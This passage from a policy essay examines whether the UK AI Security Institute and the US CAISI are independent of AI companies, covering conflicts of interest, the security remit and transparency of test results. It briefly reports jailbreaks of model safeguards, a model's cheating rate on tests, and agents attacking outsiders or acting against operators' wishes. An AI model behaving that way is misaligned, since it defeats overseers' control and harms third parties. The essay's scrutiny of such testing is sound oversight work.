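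This criticism doesn't easily extend to CAISI. According to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report published in the Hindustan Times, the order strengthened the security officials who wanted more control over testing, and some people in the administration thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

Most critics of the institutes themselves say the work is useful but not enough, which is a weaker complaint than safety theatre. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) comes near the theatre charge by calling tests "meaningless" without the power to block dangerous models or take unsafe products off the market. It compares the British arrangement to letting drug companies set the standards for testing their new drugs, with no regulator able to refuse approval. But it also says evaluations have some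 value for exploring what models can do. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute called evaluations "worth investing in" as long as legislation and enforcement supported them, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*.

"Meaningless" is too strong, because OpenAI fixed the flaws CAISI reported in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, even though CAISI had no power to block it. The drug comparison works better when a developer disagrees with an institute's finding, because the developer can then release the model anyway.

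The Ada Lovelace Institute also described how testing can become theatre without anyone intending it. Small changes to a product can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably and may override its safety features. If a developer changes a model after the test, the public may wrongly think that an institute examined the version they are using. The researchers called this a "bait-and-switch" dynamic. It is a real concern, since UK AISI was unable to check the final safeguards of GPT-5.5.

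Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argued that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight. She accepted that CAISI's security evaluations might be rigorous, but objected that they were not independent of the industry, since CAISI works through voluntary agreements and describes itself as companies' main point of contact in government. An institute could therefore run excellent tests and still be too close to the companies, so judging its closeness requires separate evidence.

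### What have the institutes agreed with the companies?

The American institute owed its existence partly to an understanding with the companies. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a former employee of the institute recalls that the Biden administration negotiated voluntary access to unreleased models with the heads of the leading developers in 2023. CAISI now has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The three agreements it signed in May 2026 cover both testing and joint "targeted research" on AI capabilities and security, according to Digital Policy Alert's *frontier AI national security testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*.

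In Britain, the agreement with Anthropic raises the hardest questions. The government announced it on February 14, 2025, the day it renamed UK AISI. The best short account of its terms is in the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Business Appointment Application* (2025), a letter of advice about a different matter. The agreement is not binding and covers five subjects:

- using Anthropic's model, Claude, to improve public services
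- good practice for using AI in the public sector
- research with UK AISI on what AI can do and the security risks it poses
- Anthropic's data on how AI affects jobs and the economy
- support for British startups and universities

The British government is therefore Anthropic's tester, possible customer and partner in economic growth under a single agreement. An official who wants Claude in public services by next year has a reason to hope that UK AISI finds nothing alarming. This doesn't show that anyone has put pressure on the testers, and Anthropic has similar arrangements with other parts of the economy that nobody finds sinister. But the tests would be easier to trust if the government negotiated them separately from its plans to use Claude.

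UK AISI has a research partnership with Google DeepMind and announced another in February 2026 with ElevenLabs, a company that makes synthetic voices. It also runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI under human control. The government launched the project in July 2025 with partners including Anthropic and Amazon, and its funding had reached £27 million by February 2026. That total doesn't show how much came from companies. If a large share did, UK AISI would depend on developers for grant money as well as for access.

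The terms that matter most for independence are those on whether a developer can see a report about its model before publication, ask for changes, delay it or stop it. Letting the developer correct factual errors would be harmless and probably useful, but letting it veto publication would make the published results much less trustworthy, because readers could not know how many bad ones had been withheld.

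### Sunak, Clifford and the rules on conflicts

Rishi Sunak launched UK AISI as prime minister and later became a paid senior adviser to Anthropic. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which then advised former ministers on new jobs, considered the post in September 2025. It found no suggestion that Sunak had made any decision in office in expectation of the role. He had met Anthropic once, at a round table with other AI companies in May 2023. The government signed its agreements with the company after he left office.

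The committee still thought that the appointment carried risks, because Sunak might appear to offer Anthropic unfair access to the government during a debate about regulating AI. It set these conditions:

- He must never use privileged information from his time in office.
- For two years after leaving office, he must not lobby the British government for Anthropic or start any contact with it on the company's behalf.
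- For the same two years, he must not advise on bids or contracts involving the government, and must keep to strategy, economics and geopolitics.

Sunak said he would give his pay to a charity he had founded with his wife, and Anthropic agreed to the conditions in writing. He had left office in July 2024, so the two-year limits expired in July 2026, only ten months after the committee's letter. The rules made it harder for him to use recent contacts but did little about influence that might last longer.

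Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic went less smoothly. He had advised both Sunak and his successor, Keir Starmer, on AI. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. On September 2, 2026, Anthropic announced that he would lead its work with governments outside the United States. He planned to keep the ARIA post.

Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister that this created "a clear conflict of interest". In the committee's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked how the government had assessed the conflict and what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. Clifford decided on September 6 to step down from ARIA.

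The science minister, McDonald (2026), replied that officials had learned of the Anthropic job on July 31 and had agreed in August, before the announcement, that Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit the company. After he resigned, the department let him remain until November 6 under stricter terms. During that time, ARIA could not partner with Anthropic and had to report every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards.

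Stan (2026) wrote in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that the original safeguards lasted five days. That fairly describes how quickly the public arrangement collapsed, though the rules continued in a tighter form. Onwurah still thought "questions remain", according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026), and McDonald asked his officials to look for ways to strengthen the process.

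Clifford chaired ARIA, not UK AISI, and nothing in the letters about him or Sunak suggests that either man influenced a test. A job at Anthropic isn't evidence of wrongdoing. The reasonable concern is that such moves may change other people's incentives and give the company inside knowledge. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, told the Greek news site Dnews that a company gains an enormous advantage when someone who has recently left government brings it inside knowledge of AI policy.

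### Where else would the testers come from?

People also move from companies to the institutes. UK AISI has recruited senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Mint reports that others came from Anthropic. These recruits may be too lenient with former colleagues, or with a company they hope to rejoin.

The institutes' best defence for hiring from AI companies is that few people elsewhere can do the work. Hatheway, though a critic, wrote that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier models work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector. An institute that refused to hire from industry would have fewer people skilled at attacking models, and would probably miss more flaws.

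The hope of a job at a developer doesn't necessarily make a tester lenient, because a red teamer who breaks a company's safeguards has shown the skill that the company wants to hire. The temptation to be lenient is probably stronger for senior staff who decide what to publish or how to describe it, because a company may not welcome an embarrassing headline. Rules against testing a recent employer, and a waiting period before staff join a company they have tested, would address most of these conflicts of interest.

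Christina Knight moved the other way, from senior policy adviser at the American institute to head of evaluations at Scale AI, the company that produced the DualChem questions with CAISI. Her move could make cooperation easier and could also give Scale an advantage over competitors. But she told a Lawfare podcast that people should stop relying on tests of a basic model to guarantee the safety of products built on it, because safety depends on who uses a product and how.

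The White House overreacted to Collin Burns's ties to Anthropic, his old employer, when it pushed him out of CAISI. The institute lost a technically skilled leader before anyone could see whether he would favour the company.

### The objection to the new focus on security

The renaming of UK AISI in 2025 brought a different complaint about independence. The institute was to work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory while AI companies were offering their models for military use. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, welcomed signs that UK AISI might investigate the risks, but warned that "superficial scrutiny" could give the systems "a clean chit before they are ready".

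Khlaaf warned that frontier models have security flaws of their own, and that an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data used to train them. A defence ministry that trained a model on secret documents could therefore leak those documents by letting people use it. She argued that such flaws are not easy to patch, and that evaluation must be "insulated from industry partnerships".

Khlaaf warned of something that might happen, and UK AISI has not publicly declared any military AI system safe. Complete separation from developers would also greatly weaken the institute's testing. It found many of its jailbreaks because developers showed it prototypes and let it read the reasoning of their safety monitors. Her argument is strongest where the government plans to use the model, because the government then has its own reason to want a good result. For those systems, a separate team with no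 part in the partnership could check the developer's claims.

Other critics objected that UK AISI would stop looking at bias. The Register, a technology news site, summed up the new policy as "Enjoy your biased, racist AI", quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* linked the change to the government's hope that less regulated innovation would bring growth.

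These critics have a point about what the institutes cover. Far more people apply for a job or a loan through an AI system than will face a biological attack, and an institute that tests only for weapons and hacking won't notice if the system treats applicants unfairly. When Peter Kyle was technology secretary, he left bias to other programmes in his department, and that department no longer exists.

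In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle defended the change by saying that the institute's staff were scientists, not politicians, and should not decide what counts as bias. He is partly right, because what counts as fair treatment is often a political question, unlike whether a recipe for nerve gas works. But a scientist can measure whether a system rejects equally qualified women more often than men, and leave ministers to decide what to do about it.

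Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". If so, it can't have been doing much on bias before 2025. This fits with complaints a year earlier from researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, who thought the tests were especially bad at assessing effects on minority communities. The renaming may therefore have ended a promise to work on bias more than any actual work on it.

The narrower remit does not look like a favour to the companies. Developers might be glad to avoid an official comparison of how biased their models are, but the institute's remaining work has produced much more damaging findings. In its announcement of the new name, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said it expected the renamed institute to boost public confidence in AI and encourage people to use it. That is one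 warning sign of safety theatre, because the aim is awkward for a body that is supposed to find faults.

### Who uses the tests as an endorsement?

A company could advertise that a government institute had tested its model but leave out the result. Customers might take this as approval, although UK AISI doesn't certify any system as safe.

In the cases already described, no developer claimed that an institute had certified its model. OpenAI came closest in 2025, when it reported UK AISI's favourable opinion of one set of safeguards. But it was just as open about the unflattering results when the institute jailbroke GPT-5.6.

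The companies benefit from the institutes. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called outside testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem", according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. OpenAI asked for CAISI to get more resources and responsibilities, and discussed with officials how to preserve the center's power. The company may value good testing. It may also prefer CAISI to the national security officials who were then gaining influence, and who might have judged its models too risky and delayed a release.

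The British government has made the clearest use of the tests as reassurance. In September 2026 the prime minister faced questions in Parliament about Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1, on the same day that one of the company's researchers put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson answered that Britain had the best-funded institute in the world, which had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before.

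The spokesperson gave no result, and UK AISI only later published its findings about Astra's simulated attacks on outsiders. Anyone who heard only that the institute had tested the model would have felt safer than the evidence justified. The institute did nothing wrong, but a government can turn a serious test into something close to theatre by citing it without the results.

### Cooperation or capture?

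People who study regulators call a public body "captured" when it comes to serve the industry it is supposed to watch. Frequent staff meetings, access granted by companies and mutual public praise are weak evidence either way, because they occur under both capture and cooperation. Better evidence would come from how an institute acts when a company and the public want different things.

A damaging report about a partner's product is better evidence that an institute is independent than company praise is that it is captured, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks an institute is equally likely to be captured or independent. If companies would praise a captured institute 95% of the time and an independent one 90% of the time, their praise raises the chance of capture only from 50% to 51%. Now suppose an independent institute has a 50% chance of publishing a damaging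 report about a close partner's product, and a captured one has a 10% chance. If such a report appears, the chance of capture falls from 50% to about 17%.

UK AISI has published several reports of this kind. It named Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the model responsible for most of the attacks on outsiders in July 2026, and Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* is typical of the headlines that followed. It also published the findings about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI is evidently willing to criticise the two companies it has worked with most closely.

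The directors' letter to Andy Burnham in November is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because some company leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, were giving similar warnings. A captured institute could have written much of the letter without annoying those leaders. Findings about a particular product are a better test of independence, because they can drive away the company's customers.

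Another check is whether developers cooperate less after an institute publishes a damaging report. In 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI soon after the institute had revealed what Mythos 5 did. This may have been retaliation, but there is no good evidence that it was. The company withheld the model from every organisation outside the United States, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri attribute the wider loss of access that month to a White House request, which they say ended after 17 days. The lost access didn't silence UK AISI, which published an even more critical investigation of Mythos 5 in October.

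Material the institute chose not to publish could still change this picture. Mint reports that UK AISI's staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements and privately voice worries about new models. The agreements protect company secrets and details that would help attackers. But if a manager softened a finding to please a developer, they would also probably prevent its original author from telling the public.

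CAISI is harder to judge in this way. It has published critical assessments of Chinese models, including one of DeepSeek mentioned in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), but the administration stopped its public reports in June 2026. If CAISI says little publicly about the flaws of American models, that may be because of the White House rather than any company.

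### Does the record fit the theatre charge?

Both institutes have led to at least one clear change to a model, so the claim that they change nothing is false. CAISI's report led OpenAI to fix ChatGPT Agent, and UK AISI's reports led OpenAI and Anthropic to strengthen their safeguards. The evidence comes mostly from the companies themselves, but they had little reason to invent embarrassing flaws. The criticism fits CAISI somewhat better in 2026, when officials seem to have paid little attention to its evaluations and companies did not credit it with finding any vulnerabilities in the system cards.

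British ministers have also acted on UK AISI's findings, most clearly in their April letter to businesses. The evidence about Burnham is more mixed. According to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, the Financial Times thought AI had seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for him when he took office in July. Tom Ough wrote in UnHerd that it took both the cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and the institute's letter to get him "truly exercised". Changing a prime minister's mind is a real effect, but a new committee and a promised summit could turn out to be the government's own safety theatre if no company has to do anything differently.

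An institute that does useful work can still do harm if it reassures people too much. Suppose, with invented figures, that its tests cut the risk from AI by 5% and that a strong law would cut it by 10%. If the institute makes ministers feel that the problem is under control, and so lowers the chance of the law by 20 percentage points, the expected loss is 2%, less than the 5% gained, and the institute is still worth having. If it lowers the chance by more than 50 points, the country would be safer without it. Nobody knows the real figures, but the British government often answers calls for a law by pointing to UK AISI's tests, which is a reason to take the possibility seriously.

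It is also unclear whether the institutes reassure the public at all. UK AISI keeps announcing that it has found a way past every model's safeguards, which an institute designed to calm people would be unlikely to do. Researchers could investigate with a simple survey, telling half the participants that a government institute had tested a model before release, telling the others nothing, and asking everyone how safe they thought the model was. If most of the first group took "tested" to mean "passed", ministers would have good reason to stop mentioning tests without giving the results.

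## Are the institutes unnecessary or ideologically biased?

Other critics complain that the institutes do too much. They put innovation first, and they see government testing as wasted effort or as the beginning of heavy regulation. They make four claims, and it is possible to accept one and reject the rest:

- The institutes exaggerate remote catastrophes because of who staffs and funds the field.
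- They repeat work that AI companies already do.
- Voluntary testing will grow into licensing, which will slow the release of new models.
- Safety rules protect large companies with closed models from small firms and open models.

### Do the institutes exaggerate remote dangers?

Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, attacked the American institute in July 2024, when the committee was about to vote on a bill to make it permanent. In his prepared remarks, which the committee published as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he accused wealthy AI entrepreneurs of hyping their products as uniquely dangerous and said the existential dangers were "all theoretical". He said their companies then placed former employees in government to write the rules, and applauded when lawmakers created a new bureaucracy that protected them from competitors.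 According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, he called the institute "radical" and said it was "run by White House political officials and members of big tech".

British critics were more moderate. In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee praised the government's safety summit but thought the government's attention was shifting "too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". During 2023 ministers had turned a taskforce meant to build British AI capability into one that evaluated risk, and disbanded two advisory boards with broader remits. The committee also warned of groupthink, in which nobody systematically challenges the dominant view.

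Many critics blame the institutes' alleged bias on effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Many members rank AI among the greatest threats to humanity. In December 2023 the leaders of the House science committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology about research grants for the new American institute. The news report *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* described the planned research partner, the RAND Corporation, as tied to the movement. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) reported that RAND had also helped shape the executive order that led to the institute.

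The lawmakers' complaints, as the news report described them, were less ideological. They objected that the agency had not been open about the grants or announced a competition for them, and they doubted the quality of safety research by outside groups. The signatories came from both parties, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023). They included Jay Obernolte and Zoe Lofgren, who both later wanted to give CAISI far more money.

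People with similar backgrounds may share blind spots, but that doesn't make their forecasts wrong. The institutes' choice of topics and the accuracy of their past forecasts are more useful evidence.

In October 2025 a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI studied cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse, and risks from autonomous systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Most of these involve people misusing AI. Only the last depends on the belief that AI might act against its operators' wishes, and agents did act that way in the institute's own tests in July 2026. Even Cruz had named cybersecurity as a risk that Congress could guard against now.

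The early budgets also suggest that the government cared about more than safety. The Lords committee reported that the institute would get about £400 million by the end of the decade, while ministers had announced £1.4 billion for supercomputers and other computing resources. The complaint about narrowness was therefore a fairer criticism of what ministers talked about than of how they spent money.

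UK AISI underestimated how fast AI's hacking ability was growing, whereas an alarmist institute would tend to overestimate progress.

But predicting what models will be able to do is different from predicting the harm they will cause. The Lords committee defined a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths in Britain and tens of billions of pounds in damage, and thought one unlikely within three years, or before early 2027. No AI disaster on that scale was publicly known by the end of November 2026. The critics may still be right that serious harm is further off than the models' abilities suggest. Even so, the committee wanted the institute to publish warning signs of catastrophic risk "as an immediate priority".

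The charge of exaggeration is strongest against the directors' November letter to Andy Burnham, because the letter warned of a danger that effective altruists have long feared, and nobody can yet check whether the warning was right.

### Were they censors?

When Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute in June 2025, he accused it of a different kind of bias. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". At a gala that evening, he said people would "voluntarily go" to the new centre for analysis and standards, according to Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

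Companies had also dealt with the old institute voluntarily. It had no power to censor, and its guidance on misuse was a non-binding draft. Carvao (2025) called Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory", because Lutnick promised both to free innovators from security standards and to keep their systems secure by those standards. The department still wanted CAISI to test for "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

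The complaint about censorship applied more to another of the agency's projects, its framework for managing the risks of generative AI. According to MeriTalk, Cruz objected that the framework listed misinformation, environmental impacts and societal bias. People can reasonably disagree about whether government should give advice on those subjects, but the complaint no longer fits either institute, since UK AISI has stopped working on bias and CAISI's published priorities don't include it.

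### Do they repeat the companies' work?

David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026 and still advises the White House, thinks developers should be responsible for safety. In CBS News's *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he said that worry about AI was "becoming a panic". His reasons, given in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), were that developers would face huge compensation claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that "the market already punishes models that behave in unpredictable or unauthorized ways". He also denied that outside evaluators are independent, calling METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

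Some evidence supports his view. Developers spend heavily on testing, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results, while no institute's finding is publicly known to have stopped a release. If the institutes only confirmed what developers already knew, their budgets would be hard to justify.

But in both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.6, the institutes found flaws that OpenAI's own checks had apparently missed. Even when UK AISI largely agreed with Anthropic about Mythos Preview, its independent confirmation was useful.

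Repeating a search also helps to estimate what everyone has missed. Ecologists use a similar method to count fish in a lake: they catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For flaws in a model, the estimate is:

Total flaws = (flaws the developer found × flaws the institute found) / flaws both found

Suppose a developer finds 20 flaws and an institute finds 15. If ten of the flaws are the same, the estimated total is 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. If only three are the same, the estimated total is 100. They have found 32, so about 68 remain. A large overlap would make the institute's work look redundant, but it would also be reassuring because it would suggest that few flaws remain.

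The method assumes that the teams search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Both teams will probably find the easy ones first, so the estimate will tend to be too low. Outsiders also can't use the method without knowing how much the teams' findings overlap.

Some of the institutes' work has no good substitute inside a company. Few people would trust OpenAI to rank its own competitors, or Anthropic to say how far Chinese models lag behind. Sacks argued for light regulation in reply to a post by Lutnick. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, connects that post with a CAISI report. He rejects Sacks's conclusion but doesn't doubt the report. Both sides could therefore argue from the same government evidence.

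Sacks's alternative is product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Europe also relies on liability, with strict rules due to start on December 9. Liability gives developers a good reason to prevent ordinary accidents. It works less well for disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $500 billion caused $2 trillion of damage, its owners would bear at most a quarter of the cost, so they would have too little reason to prevent it. Testing would still be useful under a liability system, because an institute's report could show a court what the developer knew before the harm occurred.

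### Does voluntary testing lead to licensing?

Sacks's larger fear is an "FDA for AI", a reference to the American agency that must approve new drugs before companies can sell them. In June 2026 he said that such an agency could make the United States lose its lead over China, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He estimated that lead at only six to nine months, so "every month counts". In the same interview, though, he described Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon".

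After Democrats won control of Congress in November, David Sacks predicted that Congress would introduce licensing by creating a federal department of AI that had to approve every frontier model. He said officials would then hold back models until developers dealt with the officials' concerns about disinformation, creating a system of surveillance and censorship. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), an article on a partisan site, quotes his remarks from a podcast.

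Little in the institutes' record suggests that they slow releases. The American government delayed GPT-5.6 and restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but CAISI seems to have had little to do with either decision. Officials could evidently interfere with releases without having a licensing system or relying on their own testers.

Sacks is right that a compulsory review would shorten the American lead. If every American release waited 30 days, a lead of six to nine months would fall to about five to eight. The loss wouldn't grow with each new model if developers kept working on the next one during the review. But it would be larger if they needed revenue or users' feedback from one model to build the next.

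His prediction about politics is more persuasive. Demis Hassabis's plan for a new testing body would begin with voluntary reviews and make them compulsory later. According to Freedom Bunker, Michigan's newly elected senator Abdul El-Sayed campaigned for an agency that could inspect developers and block releases. Even the Lords committee called it "naïve" to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms, and recommended mandatory tests for high-risk models.

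The debate has moved a long way, as Cruz's own position shows. Freedom Bunker, citing Reuters, reports that before the election he was negotiating a bipartisan bill that would let the government block certain unsafe models and let companies appeal in federal court. Two years earlier, he had accused the institute's supporters of taking the first steps towards European regulation.

The growing abilities of models such as Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face are more likely to have caused this change than the institutes are. In Britain, three years of voluntary testing had not led to a licence. In the United States, Trump at first cancelled the June order on voluntary testing because he feared it would be too burdensome, then signed it with one change, according to thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*.

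Licensing also needn't involve an institute. The same blog post quotes Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, who wants the government to accredit private organisations that would check developers' safety practices from inside. She said the federal government couldn't verify every model itself and shouldn't try. But an institute makes licensing easier to introduce, because a government that already employs skilled testers only has to add the legal powers. People who oppose licensing on principle have reason to worry about that, even if the testers never ask for the powers.

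### Do safety rules protect large companies?

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology startups, warned the Lords committee against letting large AI businesses form a "government-protected cartel" because of "speculative claims of AI risk". Compulsory safety tests could favour large businesses because a test can cost a small company as much as a large one. If a test cost $2 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of its revenue on it, while a startup with $10 million would spend 20%.

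Open models face a further problem because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. A law that required hard-to-break safeguards before release would therefore amount to a ban on the most capable open models, while closed developers could try to comply. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai, which works on open-source AI, told the Lords committee in evidence published by UK Parliament that open source was "part of the solution" because it lets many people examine and test the technology. The committee thought a complete ban on open models would be disproportionate and probably ineffective.

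Neither institute has imposed such a rule. They concentrate on a few frontier developers, so most startups never have to deal with them, and UK AISI gives away testing software that small firms can use. Focusing on the most capable models is defensible because they pose the greatest danger, but it may indirectly favour large companies. When UK AISI spends months attacking OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI gets expert help that a smaller competitor would have to buy.

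American developers also have a commercial interest in restrictions on open models from China. Straight Arrow News reported in July 2026 that some Chinese models cost 18 cents per million tokens, while comparable American ones cost roughly $4. On one platform, Chinese models' share of American use had stayed above 30% since February, up from an average of 11% the year before. Sacks argued that the push to restrict these models mainly served OpenAI and Anthropic, which he called a "duopoly".

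The administration had considered requiring licences for Americans to use certain Chinese companies' software, but officials who feared harming innovation stopped the proposals. The release of Kimi K3 then revived the argument. CAISI's assessments of Chinese models could help either side, because evidence that a model is dangerous supports restrictions, while evidence that it is nearly as good as American models shows what businesses would lose without it.

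### What does support from companies and officials prove?

Many companies wanted the American institute to survive. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute* reported that more than 45 technology organisations asked Congress in July 2024 to make it permanent. Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024) reported support from companies "big and small". The committee approved the bill despite Cruz's objections, and its sponsors included several Republicans. In 2026 both OpenAI and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wanted CAISI to have more resources.

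Support from large companies doesn't refute Cruz's theory, because the theory predicts it. A company that expected safety rules to keep out competitors would want a stronger institute, and so would one that sincerely wanted better testing. Meta's support is somewhat more informative, because Meta was then a leading developer of open models. Transformer reported that it endorsed the 2024 bill along with OpenAI and Microsoft, which counts against the claim that only closed developers stood to gain. But Meta is also very large, so its endorsement is little evidence of what small firms thought. The 45 signatories included safety advocates as well as companies, and their number doesn't show what a typical startup thought.

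Support from Trump's officials is better evidence against the charge of ideological bias, because they had no sympathy for the institute's origins under Biden. Obernolte, a Republican who had questioned its research grants in 2023, told a hearing in July 2026 that the attack on Hugging Face "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission", according to FedScoop. But Trump's officials also had a new reason to value the centre, since Lutnick had told it to assess foreign competitors and oppose burdensome foreign rules.

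To find out whether the institutes favour incumbents, researchers could compare how the institutes treat open and closed models of similar ability, and ask small developers how much it costs to follow their guidance. The Lords committee suggested that the government measure how new policies and standards affect competition. UK AISI's proposed international standards would be a good place to start, since small firms could point out unaffordable requirements before governments adopt them.

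## Can parliaments and the public check the institutes' work?

Outsiders can't tell whether an institute favours large companies or misses serious flaws unless they know which models it tested and what it found. Taxpayers fund both UK AISI and CAISI, so the public has a good claim to that information. In 2026 UK AISI published more of it than before, while the White House told CAISI to publish less.

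### What an outsider needs to know

The table lists what an outsider would need to judge an institute's tests, and what the public record on UK AISI contains.

| What an outsider needs to know | What the public record on UK AISI offers |
|---|---|
| Which models it tested, and when | Running totals, and the names of some models, but no full list |
| What access it had | Some conditions, such as whether safeguards were off, but rarely how many days the testers had |
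| What it found | Detailed results on hacking for several models in 2026, and pooled results for many others |
| What the developer did about it | Mostly the developer's own account |
| What the institute held back, and why | Very little |

A test score alone isn't enough, especially for AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote a paper on evaluating agents, told the Associated Press that testers who check only whether an agent booked the right flight may miss a huge mistake it made along the way. UK AISI's staff read the full record of a test before publishing a capability result, but outsiders usually have to trust that they read it well.

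An institute's publications are also hard to interpret without knowing what it left out. Suppose an institute tests 30 models and publishes ten evaluations, four of which describe a serious flaw. If it picked the ten at random, a reader could estimate that about 12 of the 30 models have such a flaw. But if the reader doesn't know how it picked them, the true number could be anything from four to 24, and the reader can't tell from the ten reports whether the institute hid its worst findings.

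### From anonymous models to named ones

For much of UK AISI's history, the public knew that it had tested many models but could read about few of them. Raconteur counted only two detailed evaluations, of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The article is undated but appears to date from June 2025 or later, because it uses the name CAISI, which the American institute received that month. In October 2025, ministers said UK AISI had tested more than 30 models. If both counts are right, it had published detailed evaluations of fewer than one in 15 of them.

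That ratio is rough. Raconteur gave the wrong year for the institute's founding, so its count may not be reliable either. Some of the 30 models may also have been minor versions that needed only a short test.

According to Raconteur, the institute had also evaluated 22 anonymised models, and 1.8 million attempts to get round their safeguards produced more than 62,000 harmful results. Every model's safeguards failed at least once. So many attempts probably came from one large exercise, such as a contest open to many attackers, rather than from 22 separate evaluations.

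About 3.4% of the attempts succeeded, but this average is little use to anyone choosing a model. If each model faced the same number of attempts, the average would be the same whether all 22 models were equally weak or attempts succeeded about three-quarters of the time against one model and almost never against the other 21.

Anonymous results can still show that a weakness is common across the industry, and developers may share models more readily if they don't risk bad publicity. But MPs can't ask a company about a flaw if they don't know its model has it, and other researchers can't repeat the test. For example, UK AISI reported a 40-fold improvement in safeguards in December 2025, but outsiders can't check it because the summary didn't name the two models involved.

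The institute's evaluation of Mythos Preview in April 2026 was much easier to check, because the institute named the model and the next best one, and gave the number of attempts and the main limits of the test. That summer it compared named open-weight models with named closed ones.

Clark (2026) reported that comparison in his newsletter, *Import AI 465*. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which made the closed models in the comparison, so he was well placed to spot an error in the institute's figures. The institute called the work its "first public analysis" of how far open models trail closed ones in hacking, which suggests that officials may have seen earlier estimates in private.

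By October UK AISI had also named the models that attacked outsiders in its July incident and those that did so in its later simulations. This is an improvement, but the institute still chooses which results to publish. The most detailed public results concern hacking. On biological weapons, the public mostly sees pooled scores and whatever developers put in their system cards.

### What secrecy protects

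Institutes have three main reasons to keep results private: security, commercial confidence and continued access to models. Each covers different information.

Security is the strongest reason for withholding details, but it justifies less secrecy than people might assume. A working jailbreak or a corrected recipe for a nerve agent would help attackers. Test questions also need protection, which is why Scale AI didn't give developers the questions from DualChem, the chemistry test it produced with CAISI.

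But an institute can usually say which model it tested, when, and that a jailbreak worked, without helping anyone to repeat it. OpenAI disclosed that UK AISI had broken GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, and didn't need to explain how. If a flaw is still open, the institute can wait to publish until the developer has fixed it.

Commercial confidence covers a developer's plans for an unreleased model, the design of its safeguards and anything else a competitor could copy. Much of this stops being secret when the model goes on sale. There seems to be little reason to keep the list of models tested confidential after that, but ministers have declined to give a "running commentary" on it.

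The wish to keep access is harder to limit as a reason for secrecy, because it could justify hiding any result that embarrasses a developer, especially the worst ones. An institute could fairly reply that publishing one such result might lose it the chance to find flaws in the next five models. Events in 2026 suggest that this risk is real but smaller than it sounds. UK AISI published GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate in July, and OpenAI still let it test GPT-6 Astra before release.

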